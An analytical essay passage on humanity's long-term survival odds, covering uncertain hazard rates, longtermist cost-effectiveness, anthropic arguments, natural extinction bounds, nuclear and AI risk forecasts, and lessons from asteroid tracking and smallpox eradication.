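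The colliders were a hard case because leaving them switched off carried almost no danger. When the alternative is dangerous too, as it often is, a much weaker safety claim is enough. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on public risk assessment, points out that when people can't avoid a choice, doing nothing is just one of the options, and they have to work with rough probabilities from expert judgment. If the present risk is 1% per century, a new order whose builders claimed a risk of 1 in 100 million would be well worth having even if the possibility of a flaw in their argument meant that nobody could credibly claim less than 1 in 10,000.

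People deciding how much to spend on getting through this century need even less certainty. By Thorstad's method of calculation, survival is enormously valuable if there is a fair chance that later centuries will be very safe. A one-in-a-thousand or even one-in-ten chance that the argument for that safety is wrong would hardly change this.

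## The case from uncertainty about the risk rate

Someone who thinks the risk will probably stay high may still allow some chance that it is very low, since an argument that humanity will always be in danger could be mistaken. On this view, humanity's chance of lasting a million years depends almost entirely on how likely it is that the rate is very low, rather than on the average of the possible rates.

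### Compounding the average

Suppose that someone is 90% confident that the risk is 1% in every century, and gives the other 10% to a risk of one in a million. The average of the two is 0.9%. Compounding that average over the 10,000 centuries in a million years gives

(1 − 0.009)^10,000 ≈ 5 in 10^40,

which is as good as nothing. The correct method is to work out the chance of survival at each rate first, and then average the results:

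0.9 × 0.99^10,000 + 0.1 × 0.999999^10,000 ≈ 10%.

The first term is about 2 in 10^44, so practically the whole 10% comes from the second.

The rate here is unknown but the same in every century, so a world that is safe in one century is safe in all of them. Compounding the average rate would be right if each century instead drew its own rate independently, with a 10% chance of a safe one. The average gives the right risk for the next century and almost the right chance of surviving ten centuries, but over longer periods compounding it always understates the chance of survival.

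Anyone who survives also learns something about the rate, because survival is more likely if the rate is low. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives these figures:

| Time survived | Chance of getting that far | Credence in the low rate | Estimated risk in the next century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 0.9% |
| 10,000 years | 43% | 23% | 0.77% |
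| 50,000 years | 11% | 94% | 0.06% |
| 100,000 years | 10% | 99.96% | 0.0005% |

The estimated risk falls by a factor of more than a thousand, even though no century is safer than the one before it. It falls only because most of the possible worlds with the high rate have already ended.

Credence in the low rate rises very slowly at first. Surviving one more century raises it from 10% to about 10.1%, and reaching 50% takes roughly 22,000 years. Humanity could therefore already be safe and remain unsure of it for several times the length of recorded history.

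### The economics of an unknown rate

Economists worked out this mathematics for a different purpose. Said (2018) points out in *Hyperbolic discounting* that a promised reward with a 60% chance of arriving is worth 60% of the same reward today. A survival curve can therefore also serve as a discount curve.

Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, asked how to value the distant effects of projects such as climate policy when nobody knows what future interest rates will be. He showed that people should average the discount factors, meaning what a future dollar is worth today in each scenario, and should not average the interest rates. For survival, let p_j be the credence in a constant hazard rate r_j. The chance of surviving to time t is then

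S(t) = Σ p_j e^(−r_j t),

and the hazard rate that survivors should estimate at that time is

R(t) = Σ w_j(t) r_j, where w_j(t) = p_j e^(−r_j t)/S(t).

The weights w_j are the updated credences. Those on high rates shrink faster than those on low ones, so R(t) falls towards the lowest rate that had any credence at the start. Weitzman also derived the speed of the fall:

dR/dt = −Σ w_j(t) (r_j − R(t))².

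The right-hand side is minus the variance of the rates under the current weights. The estimate therefore falls fastest when people are most unsure of the rate, and it stops falling once only one rate remains credible.

In the same year, the biologist Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, applied the idea to hazards directly. Someone who faces a known, constant hazard should discount future rewards exponentially. People in experiments depart from this pattern, as if the danger of losing the reward became smaller with longer delays. Sozou's explanation is that they don't know the hazard rate. If their beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance of survival is

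S(t) = 1/(1 + kt).

If the risk rate is uncertain, with a mean of 1% per century, the chance of lasting a million years is about 1%, and the chance of lasting a billion years is about 1 in 100,000. If the rate were known to be 1% per century, the chance of lasting a million years would be about 4 in 10^44.

The estimated hazard in this case is k/(1 + kt), which falls too slowly to leave any chance of surviving forever. People can assign a nonzero chance to surviving forever only if they give some credence to risks whose sum over all time is finite, such as a rate of exactly zero. Engineers sometimes make a similar allowance for the possibility that a system is perfect.

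The argument also requires the low rate to last. Weitzman noted that if low rates can persist for a very long time but not forever, his result holds for distant centuries but fails for still more distant millennia. In the worked example, suppose a world with the low rate has a 1-in-1,000 chance each century of moving permanently to a risk of 1% per century. The chance of lasting a million years then drops from 10% to about 1 in 200,000. The original 10% therefore has to be the credence that humanity becomes very safe and stays so, and sceptics such as Thorstad doubt that it will.

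### Tarsney's comparison of two grants

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Tarsney uses an uncertain risk rate to test whether improving the far future is worth the money. He compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on existential risk would raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by 2 in 10^14, a figure he deliberately set very low.

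The value of that extra chance depends on how long its effect lasts. Tarsney lets r be the annual rate of events that would cancel the effect. These are mostly later existential catastrophes, but also include the arrival of another civilisation that would have replaced humanity anyway. He keeps r constant after the first thousand years, partly for simplicity and partly to avoid favouring longtermism. He finds the time of perils hypothesis plausible but speculative.

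In his first model, humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, and the value of civilisation grows with the number of stars it reaches. The work on existential risk is the better use of money if r is below about 1.35 in 10,000 a year, or 1.3% a century. In his second model, humanity stays on Earth at its present size, and r has to be below about 1.2 in 100 million a year.

These thresholds would matter a great deal if people knew r, but Tarsney argues that they should assign probabilities to a range of values. In part of that range, the value of the grant rises about ten-thousandfold each time r falls tenfold, so a small probability of a low rate can outweigh all the higher rates. He thinks it would be overconfident to put the probability of settling the stars below one in a thousand, or to put the probability that r is one in a million a year or lower, given settlement,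 below one in a thousand. Together these two minimums give the favourable case one chance in a million. Work on existential risk still has at least 47 times the expected value of the health programmes, even if r is one in a thousand a year in every other case.

That result is about value, and the chance of survival in the same calculation is tiny. If Tarsney's minimums were exact credences and every cancelling event were a catastrophe, humanity would have about a one in 2.7 million chance of lasting a million years beyond the first thousand. Tarsney offers the minimums as cautious limits, not his best estimates. Even so, someone can accept his whole argument for reducing existential risk and still think a very long future is almost impossible.

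### A dangerous stage, then a chance of lasting

The reader who preferred a two-stage picture to Thorstad's constant rate also gave an example in which humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 1-in-10,000 chance of lasting a billion years. In the example, people today can affect only the first stage. The overall chance of lasting a billion years is one in a million. To raise it by 10^-8, the size of the reduction in risk in Bostrom's calculation, people would have to raise the chance of surviving the first stage from 1% to 1.01%.

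Thorstad asked how low a constant risk rate must be to give even a 10^-8 chance of surviving a billion years, and he thought most academic readers would find the answer implausibly low. The two-stage picture avoids his question because it doesn't require anyone to believe that the rate is that low. If the rate after the first stage were known and constant, it would have to be about 9 in 10 million per century to give a 1-in-10,000 chance of surviving a billion years. But someone who is almost certain that the later risk is 1% per century could reach the same 1 in 10,000 by assigning a 1-in-10,000 probability to the risk being negligible.

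In his reply, Thorstad defended a constant rate as a rough average across centuries, provided that the risk doesn't vary much between them. He also said that when most of the danger comes early, using the average makes the future look more valuable than it is, because less of that future is likely to happen. He is right when the risk is known to vary over time. But when the risk rate is constant and we are uncertain what it is, using the average makes survival look less likely than it is.

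The same disagreement arose over a model from the research organisation Rethink Priorities. *How bad would human extinction be?* covers twenty combinations of risk and value over time. In its example of a time of perils, the risk is 0.22% a year for a century, which gives about a one-in-five chance of extinction over that century. The risk then drops to 0.01% a year, a figure chosen "for no particular reason". In another set of scenarios, the risk declines gradually towards a level above zero.

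A commenter objected that even a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year leaves almost no chance of surviving another million years, about 4 in 10^44. At that rate, a civilisation that had survived for two million years since its time of perils would still face the same risk the next year and have almost no chance of reaching three million. Most people would conclude from such a record that its risk was much lower.

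The commenter suggested treating the risk rate as unknown and updating the estimate after each century survived. If every risk per century from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the start, people who reach the nth century should put that century's risk at 1/(n + 1), which falls too slowly for anyone to survive forever. One of the model's defenders answered that the floor seems less pessimistic when stated as a 99% chance of surviving each century, but conceded that a much lower floor might be more realistic and that they had no strong intuitions about risk over millennia.

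The criticism is sound, because assuming a fixed floor means being certain about the number that matters most over long periods, and nobody has grounds for that certainty. But allowing for every possible rate doesn't by itself make a long future likely. With the commenter's starting beliefs, the chance of lasting a million years is 1 in 10,001.

Rethink Priorities also generalised the time of perils to several *great filters*, meaning dangerous periods separated by safer ones. Suppose a civilisation is perfectly safe except for one filter every 100,000 years, each with a 20% chance of extinction. It has about an 11% chance of lasting a million years and practically none of lasting a billion. Its survivors might wrongly take the safe periods between filters as evidence that the risk rate is very low.

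### Where the 10% comes from

In the worked example, the 10% chance of a long future comes directly from the 10% credence in a low risk rate. A starting credence of 60% would give a chance of about 60%, and a credence of one in a million would give a chance of about one in a million. The calculation doesn't help in choosing the starting credence.

Ignorance about the risk is a poor guide to the chance of survival, because it can be expressed in more than one way. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, consider civilisations that must survive a number of early threats to become long-lived. If nobody knows what fraction of civilisations succeeds, it may seem fair to treat every fraction from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives an even chance of success. But it seems just as fair to treat the survival rate for each threat this way. With N independent threats, the chance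 of surviving them all is then 2^-N, which is about 3% for five threats and 0.1% for ten, before considering any evidence about the threats.

The answer therefore depends on how someone counts threats. Engineered pandemics could be one threat, or a separate threat for each family of virus. The answer also depends on whether the uncertainties are independent. Suppose a single unknown quality, such as general competence, gives a civilisation the same chance of surviving every threat, and every value of that chance is equally likely. The chance of surviving N threats is then 1/(N + 1), or about 9% for ten. This is nearly a hundred times better than the 2^-10 for independent uncertainties, for the same reason that survival is more likely under an unknown rate than under a known rate equal to its average.

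Gerig and colleagues add a more controversial reason for pessimism. If most civilisations became long-lived, almost everyone who ever existed would live in an old and enormous one. Finding ourselves in a young one is therefore evidence that few last. If a long-lived civilisation contains a million times as many people as a short-lived one, this evidence lowers our chance of lasting from 50% to about 7%.

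The size of the drop also depends on the prior, the beliefs someone starts with. The three consider two priors under which civilisations face about three threats on average and have an even chance of surviving each. Under both, the chance of success before the update is about 40%. (They print 80%, but their formulas give half that.) If long-lived civilisations are a billion times as large, the chance after the update is about 2% under one prior and about 4 in a million under the other, because the second gives more probability to a very large number of threats.

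This assumes people should think of themselves as picked at random from everyone who actually exists. If they should instead include everyone who might have existed, the evidence from living early cancels out. Gerig and colleagues disagree among themselves about which assumption is right, so this update is a weak reason to abandon a 10% credence.

Evidence from survival can't settle the matter either, at least not for a very long time. The beliefs in each row of this table imply the same average risk today, 0.9% per century:

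| Beliefs about the risk per century | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years | 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0.9% | 91% | 40% | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 |
| 90% on 1%, 10% on 1 in 1 million | 91% | 43% | 10% | 0.0005% |
| 90% on 1%, 10% on 1 in 100 million | 91% | 43% | 10% | 9% |
| Exponential distribution, mean 0.9% | 92% | 53% | 1.1% | 0.001% |

Humanity's survival over the next thousand years would be almost no evidence for one row over another. The second and third rows give nearly the same chance of survival for the first million years, but over a billion years the third row's chance is about 20,000 times as high.

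In a 2026 preprint, Sepulveda-Jimenez finds that the choice of model affects the estimated chance of an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation more than the evidence does, even over a thousand years. He compares three kinds of model. In the first, risk is high for a while and then drops. In the second, the world moves at random between conditions that carry competing dangers. In the third, the hazard depends on how fast technological capabilities and governance develop. He fits the models to forecasts of human extinction by 2100 from a large forecasting tournament, and derives a natural background rate from humanity's past survival.

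The median estimate ranges from about 1% to about 49% across models. This spread is wider than the uncertainty within any one model, and almost all of it comes from the choice of model structure. Sepulveda-Jimenez concludes that a single figure for long-term existential risk mainly reflects the modeller's assumptions. He was unlikely to find otherwise, since the forecasts are themselves opinions and stop at 2100. Over a million years, the evidence would influence the answer even less.

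A reasonable credence in a low rate therefore has to come from arguments about how the world works. *AGI and Lock-in* gives some reason for a credence well above zero, though it estimates only what is feasible. Tarsney suggests that a civilisation that has survived another thousand years probably doesn't face extremely severe threats. But he also notes that risk seems to have risen over the past century, which is some reason to expect even greater dangers in the future.

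The view gives pessimists some reason to be less confident. Someone who thinks humanity has less than a 1% chance of lasting a million years must be at least 97% confident that the risk won't settle at or below 1 in 10,000 per century. Thorstad's criticisms of the arguments for a lasting fall in risk don't justify that much confidence. But a pessimist can accept this, put the chance of lasting that long at 10%, and still expect catastrophe.

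### Small credences in vast futures

If a one-in-a-million credence in a low rate can decide where money should go, people with very odd beliefs can justify almost anything. Tarsney takes this worry seriously and calls such choices Pascalian, after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite reward is worth betting on. He thinks that, on pessimistic assumptions, the advantage of working on existential risk might depend on a combination of events with a probability of about 1 in 10^18.

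The expected value can even be infinite. Suppose that every century is worth the same and that every risk per century from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The chance of surviving n centuries is then 1/(n + 1). These chances add up without limit, so the expected number of centuries is infinite, although the chance of surviving forever is zero. Rethink Priorities showed that the expected value of the future is finite in all twenty of its scenarios, but each scenario has a known floor on the risk. Another commenter pointed out that the expected value can be infinite when the floor is uncertain and might be arbitrarily close to zero.

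Weitzman found the same problem in climate economics. In *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting*, he shows that an infinitesimal probability of a discount rate near zero can make the expected harm from warming grow towards infinity, a result he calls disturbing.

Tarsney answers that the probabilities may not be so small. Someone might think that $1 million can improve humanity's chances by one in 10 million, and that settlement of the stars and a very low r are each more likely than not. That person's decision would change only if they ignored outcomes with a combined probability of 1 in 100 million or more. That probability is still small, but it is ten billion times larger than the pessimist's. An anonymous reviewer of the paper thought that some of the optimistic assumptions about space might deserve a probability as low as 1 in 10^1000. Tarsney calls this overconfident,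 though he admits that the evidence doesn't plainly refute it. He finds choices like this one borderline under a rule he has proposed elsewhere for when people may ignore small probabilities.

These difficulties arise from multiplying a small probability by an enormous value, which a claim about survival doesn't involve. A 10% chance of lasting a million years is an ordinary probability. But while the size of the future can make up for a small credence in a calculation of expected value, it doesn't make survival more likely. If there is only one chance in a billion that the risk will become and stay very low, humanity has about one chance in a billion of a very long future.

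## What the record of past risks shows

Humanity's survival so far is one source of evidence about whether the risk can become very low. Our species has survived natural dangers for at least 200,000 years but nuclear weapons for only about eighty, so its survival is much better evidence about asteroids and volcanoes than about anything people have built.

### Natural dangers

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses humanity's record of survival to estimate how high the natural risk of extinction could be before that survival would have been extremely unlikely. The record reflects all natural hazards, including undiscovered ones that adding up the probabilities of known hazards would miss.

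If humanity's extinction rate is a constant μ per year, its chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). For several possible starting dates, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated the rate that would give humanity a one-in-ten chance of surviving to the present, and the rate that would give it a one-in-a-million chance. They are modestly confident that the true rate is below the first figure and nearly certain that it is below the second.

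| Start of the record | Length in years | Annual risk that makes survival 10 times less likely | Annual risk that makes survival a million times less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, from fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, from a fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 256,000 | 1 in 42,000 |
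| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

All the bounds assume that natural risk is no higher today than it was for our ancestors. That seems reasonable, because people now live almost everywhere, eat almost anything and number in the billions. If the rate varied in the past, the same bounds still apply to its average.

The lowest bound, 1 in 870,000, also assumes that *Homo sapiens* is at least as hard to kill off as the genus *Homo* as a whole. Several species of *Homo* died out during those two million years, so the long record shows only that at least one species always survived. Trammell and Aschenbrenner rely on this bound when they set natural risk aside, but a cautious estimate would use one of the higher bounds.

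Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked their bounds against other evidence. Estimated extinction rates for mammals range from 0.023 to 1.8 per species per million years, which is broadly consistent with even the lowest bound. The typical species on the human branch of the family tree lasted between 600,000 and one million years.

Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across strike Earth about once every 6 million years. By one estimate, very large volcanic eruptions happen as often as once every 17,000 years, but they don't usually threaten extinction. People in South Africa thrived before and after the most severe eruption of the past two million years, which happened 74,000 years ago.

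These are upper bounds, so the true risk may be far lower, but even the lowest bound is well above the level at which humanity would be likely to survive for a billion years.

Mass extinctions give a rough idea of the natural risk that might remain if only the worst events could end humanity. The fossil record contains 18 in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. If any such event would end humanity and nothing else in nature would, humanity would have about a 97% chance of lasting another million years, but practically no chance of lasting a billion. If only events as large as the five largest were fatal, the chance of lasting a billion years would be about 1 in 10,000. So a civilisation could probably last a million years without much protection from nature, but to last a billion it would have to stop the kinds of disasters that have killed most species on Earth.

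### What survivors can learn from surviving

As Tegmark and Bostrom argued about the Earth, a record of survival may be poor evidence of safety, because only survivors can look back. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this leads people to underestimate the risk of the worst disasters. In their example, a giant eruption has an even chance of happening in each million years, and humanity has only a 10% chance of surviving one. With P as the chance of an eruption and Q as the chance of surviving it, the chance that survivors will find an eruption in their past is

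PQ/(1 − P + PQ) = 0.05/0.55 = 1/11.

The true chance is 5.5 times as high. The gap grows without limit as eruptions become deadlier, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we cannot use history to reliably estimate the chance of events certain to kill everyone.

To address this worry, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose that early humans had to take a further step, such as acquiring language or science, before anyone could study the past. If a long time had to pass before that step, every observer would find a long record of survival.

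But suppose the step that produces observers happens by chance and would typically take a million years, while extinction typically comes after a thousand. Almost every lineage would then die out before producing observers. The few that succeed would do so early, after about a thousand years on average, so their observers would find a short record. Humanity's record of 200,000 years is therefore still evidence against a high extinction rate. Even when the step is extremely unlikely in any given year, the bounds on the extinction rate rise by less than a factor of two.

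The bounds fail only if observers almost never appear early. In the extreme case, where observers always take exactly 200,000 years to appear, surviving that long is no evidence about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. If extinction typically came after 10,000 years, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 would have been about 1 in 500 million (their paper gives 1 in 200 million). Anyone who accepts that humanity was that lucky should also accept at least as high a chance that observers could have appeared much sooner. The timing of these steps does seem to vary a good deal, since some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

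Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the bounds need no correction. He agrees that survivors of a dangerous history will usually find fewer disasters in it than the true chance would suggest. But a high chance of disaster also makes it unlikely that anyone survives, and these two effects cancel.

Suppose people look back over 22 periods and find two eruptions, both of which humanity survived. That record is about 5,000 times more likely if the chance of an eruption is 1 in 11 per period than if it is 1 in 2. How deadly eruptions are does not affect this comparison, because humanity had to survive two of them in either case. Survivors should therefore estimate the chance of an eruption from the frequency they observe, as they would estimate a coin's chance of landing heads.

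Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth and whose existence never depended on ours. Unlike us, she could have discovered that humanity was extinct. But she has the same evidence about volcanoes as we do, so we should reach the same conclusion.

He thinks Snyder-Beattie and colleagues went wrong in their formal correction by taking it for granted that humans became observers. That fact is itself evidence, because a high extinction rate would probably have prevented it. The chance that humans survive to the present and are observers by then is

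F × e^(−μt),

where F is the chance that humans who have lasted this long have become observers. For natural dangers, F doesn't depend on μ, so it drops out when we compare one extinction rate with another. What remains is the formula that gave the original bounds, and this is true even if observers always take 200,000 years to appear.

Thomas seems to be right, though his argument assumes that people should set their expectations by the known chances, however many observers each outcome would leave. Some philosophers would reject that assumption, which is related to the dispute that divides Gerig and his colleagues. Other evidence avoids the dispute because our existence never depended on what it records. One example is the extinction rates of other mammals. Another, from Tegmark and Bostrom, is that none of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange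 matter in 4.6 billion years.

### Eighty years of nuclear weapons

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the annual risk of nuclear war were constant, 81 years without one would rule out only rates above about 3.7% a year, at 95% confidence. At that rate, nuclear war would be almost certain within a century.

The record also does little to distinguish between lower rates. The chance of 81 quiet years is 44% if the risk is 1% a year and 92% if it is 0.1%, so the record favours the lower rate by only about two to one. For any record without failures, halving the upper bound on the risk requires doubling the record's length. Ruling out a risk of 1% a year would take about 300 years of peace.

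A constant rate is a much more doubtful assumption for nuclear war than for volcanoes. The world's arsenals grew from a handful of bombs to about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s and then shrank to fewer than 15,000, while the number of nuclear states rose from one to nine. At most, the years without nuclear war put an upper limit on the average risk over that period, but they don't limit the risk in a future crisis between different governments with different weapons.

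*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, a forum post, disputes the idea that surviving the Cold War is no evidence about the risk because nobody would be here if it had gone badly. The objection is well founded, and there is also a simpler reason to count the evidence. Most nuclear wars would leave many people alive to record them. If one in a thousand nuclear wars caused extinction, 99.9% of the worlds that had one would still contain survivors who knew about it.

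The same point limits what we can learn about existential risk from the record. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, a 3.7% annual chance of war would mean about a 0.4% risk of extinction per century. Nobody has observed a large nuclear war, so the one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption we can't check against the record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the same figure to compare the risk of extinction from nuclear war with the risk from natural causes. John F. Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even". At one in three, the risk of extinction that year would have been more than four times their most cautious bound on natural risk, and more than 250 times their lowest.

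They conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones. The comparison makes this plausible, but Kennedy's odds were one man's judgement during a crisis. The argument does not depend only on nuclear weapons. A hundred years ago, hardly anyone would have listed nuclear war or climate change as a way humanity could end, and a long record of survival is no evidence that we are safe from dangers that didn't exist during that time.

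Some dangers are partly natural and partly technological. Modern travel could spread a new disease that would once have stayed local, and a government could mistake a small asteroid's explosion for a nuclear attack. The bounds on natural risk still help a little here. For a natural disease to have a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, modern conditions must have made such diseases between 14 and 870 times more dangerous, depending on the bound. Anyone who claims a risk that high has to explain how modern conditions did this.

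### What forecasters expect

Without a long record, people have to rely on judgement. The largest organised attempt to collect such judgements was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. As the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together experts on particular dangers and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert at 6%. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive.

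*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes a forecasting exercise in which superforecasters and experts first made forecasts alone, then argued in separate groups and later in mixed ones, revising their numbers as they went. The participants had good reason to take the task seriously, and most spent dozens of hours on it, but the two sides still disagreed at the end.

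Clancy's figures for biological dangers show that superforecasters and experts disagreed much more about whether a pandemic would kill everybody than about whether a terrible one would happen. The final median forecast for an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of people by 2100 was 4% among superforecasters and about 10% among experts. But Clancy calculates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly risk of extinction 140 times as high as the superforecasters' forecasts do.

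*Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, gives some support to the lower figures. It points out that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill nearly everyone in every environment people inhabit, leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children, and defeat every attempt to respond. The experts could answer that a danger that is intelligent, or designed by an intelligent opponent, would not leave survival to chance the way a natural disaster does.

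The disagreement persists in more recent surveys. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey conducted in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 if AI progress is slow, and a 10% chance if progress by 2030 is rapid. With rapid progress, the median for a catastrophe on that scale from any cause was 15%. Most such catastrophes would not be existential, because billions of people would survive them.

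People who work on existential risk give much higher figures. In February 2026, 59 of them who attended a meeting on the subject gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. People who think the danger is small rarely choose to work on preventing it, so this group was bound to lean towards high estimates. Several of them also doubted that a world run by AI would always be a catastrophe, and one put the chance of extinction itself below 10%.

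The figures are therefore partly about different events, but there is also a real disagreement over what should count as evidence. People who start from the long record of survival will want strong reasons to predict a disaster that has never happened, while those who start from a particular technology and ask what could go wrong will give the past less weight. The experts surveyed in 2026 also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a much larger one.

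Accuracy on short-term questions hasn't shown whose estimates of extinction risk to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers from the 2022 tournament. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about extinction. Neither group did better than a forecast that extended current trends.

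The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. This is a reason to give less weight to superforecasters who think the danger is low because AI will develop slowly, but not to those who think AI will develop quickly and still not kill everyone.

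Even the superforecasters' 1% is well over 100,000 times the rate that would give humanity an even chance of lasting a billion years. Both groups would therefore need to expect an enormous fall in risk to believe that humanity could last that long.

### Asteroids

The estimated risk from large asteroids has already fallen a long way. In 1998 the US Congress asked NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, and by 2011 astronomers had done so. None of the asteroids they found is on course to hit the Earth in the next hundred years.

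In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates how much finding asteroids has reduced the known risk of an impact. An asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres across hits the Earth in about one century in 6,000. Astronomers have found about 95% of them, so the remaining risk comes from the other 5%, and the chance of an impact in the next century is about 1 in 120,000. For asteroids more than 10 kilometres across, the chance falls from 1 in 1.5 million in an average century to less than 1 in 150 million in the next. If every impact of that size ended humanity, the average rate would be about ten times too high for an even chance of lasting a billion years, and the new rate would be about ten times lower than necessary.

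Asteroid searches showed that the known asteroids were going to miss Earth, as they would have even if nobody had looked. Humanity therefore learned that the risk it faced was lower than the average for a century, and it gained the chance to act if a future search finds an asteroid that will hit. In 2022 NASA showed that deflection is possible in principle by crashing a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changing its orbit around a larger one.

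Knowledge of asteroid orbits lasts, but it goes out of date. Small forces and close passes by planets gradually make predicted orbits less reliable. Over millions of years, near-Earth asteroids collide with planets or the Sun, or leave the solar system, and new ones arrive from the asteroid belt. If a civilisation stopped tracking asteroids, its impact risk would slowly return to that of an average century.

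Some objects that could hit Earth may also be missing from the catalogue. Astronomers may detect a comet from the outer solar system only a year or so before it hits. Ćirković and colleagues note that direct searches are now a better guide to the danger than old craters, but they leave open a faint possibility that telescopes have missed many large, dark objects.

Deflection technology could also increase the risk. In 1994, Sagan and the astronomer Steven Ostro argued that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it, an argument Thorstad borrows. Large impacts are so rare that the misuse of a deflection system could easily be the greater danger. Even a 1-in-50,000 chance per century of someone using the system to direct a large asteroid at the Earth would exceed the remaining risk from undiscovered asteroids between 1 and 10 kilometres across.

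Using a deflection system to steer an asteroid at an enemy would be difficult, because an attacker would need a suitable asteroid and perhaps years of work that other countries could watch. A government would have easier ways to kill its enemies. Still, the risk of misuse favours searching first and building a powerful deflection system only when there is an asteroid to deflect. Searches brought most of the fall in estimated risk, and they don't give anyone a way to steer asteroids.

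### Smallpox

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign against it in 1967, when it was still infecting more than 10 million people a year. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The virus had no animal host, so it is unlikely to return naturally.

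Smallpox no longer spreads naturally, but people can still cause an outbreak. In 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox after the virus apparently escaped from a laboratory in her building. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still officially hold the virus, and governments at the WHO have repeatedly postponed a decision to destroy it. Most countries stopped routine vaccination once the disease had gone, so few people under fifty have any immunity, and a new outbreak might be worse than one in 1970.

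Destroying the remaining smallpox stocks may no longer be enough to prevent the virus's return, because it could be rebuilt from synthetic DNA. In January 2018, Canadian researchers reported that they had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, this way. *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era*, a 2020 review, estimates that the work cost about $100,000 and took about six months, and treats it as evidence that other viruses in the family could return in the same way. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, a June 2026 article, many people had thought it infeasible to build viruses of this family, and the result led the US government and DNA suppliers to consider stronger checks on orders.

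The researchers had no hostile purpose. A biotechnology company funded the work, hoping to develop a smallpox vaccine. Koblentz (2018) argues in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* that the scientific case for such a vaccine was weak and the business case even weaker. If he is right, a small commercial project with little likely benefit was enough to weaken a safeguard built by a worldwide campaign.

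To guard against the return of smallpox, DNA suppliers can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and several governments keep stocks of vaccine. But safety now depends on their continuing to do so, whereas eradication had seemed to make further effort unnecessary. Knowledge helps keep the risk from asteroids low, but knowing how to build a virus means that the eradication of smallpox could be reversed.

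### How far the successes carry over

The work on asteroids and smallpox shows that a single project can reduce a particular danger by a factor of twenty, a hundred or more. These projects required money, patience and a good method, but they did not require people to become much wiser or settle space, changes that Thorstad doubts could produce reductions on that scale.

Asteroids and smallpox were unusually favourable cases. Asteroids follow predictable orbits, and no country gains from being hit by one. Smallpox caused an obvious rash, spread only between people and had a vaccine that gave lasting protection. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign against it, even during the Cold War. Polio has been harder to eradicate, and the campaign that began in 1988 is still unfinished. The risks from nuclear weapons and powerful AI are harder still to eliminate, because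 governments and companies want these technologies.

Eradicating smallpox and tracking large asteroids did little to reduce total existential risk. Smallpox alone would probably never have ended humanity, and large asteroids were always a tiny part of the risk. Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe in the next century already accounts for both successes. During the same decades, people developed the tools to engineer pathogens and began to build AI systems that many experts fear. Total risk can therefore rise even when particular risks fall sharply.

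More years of survival would change few minds soon, because even someone who puts the risk at 20% per century thinks humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the next one. At that level of risk, humanity would have to survive 14 centuries before the chance of such a record fell below 5%. Forecasts will provide some evidence sooner. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave a 9% chance that Bostrom would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, while superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, the experts' views on AI will deserve more weight, though the result will not show whether AI is likely to kill everyone.

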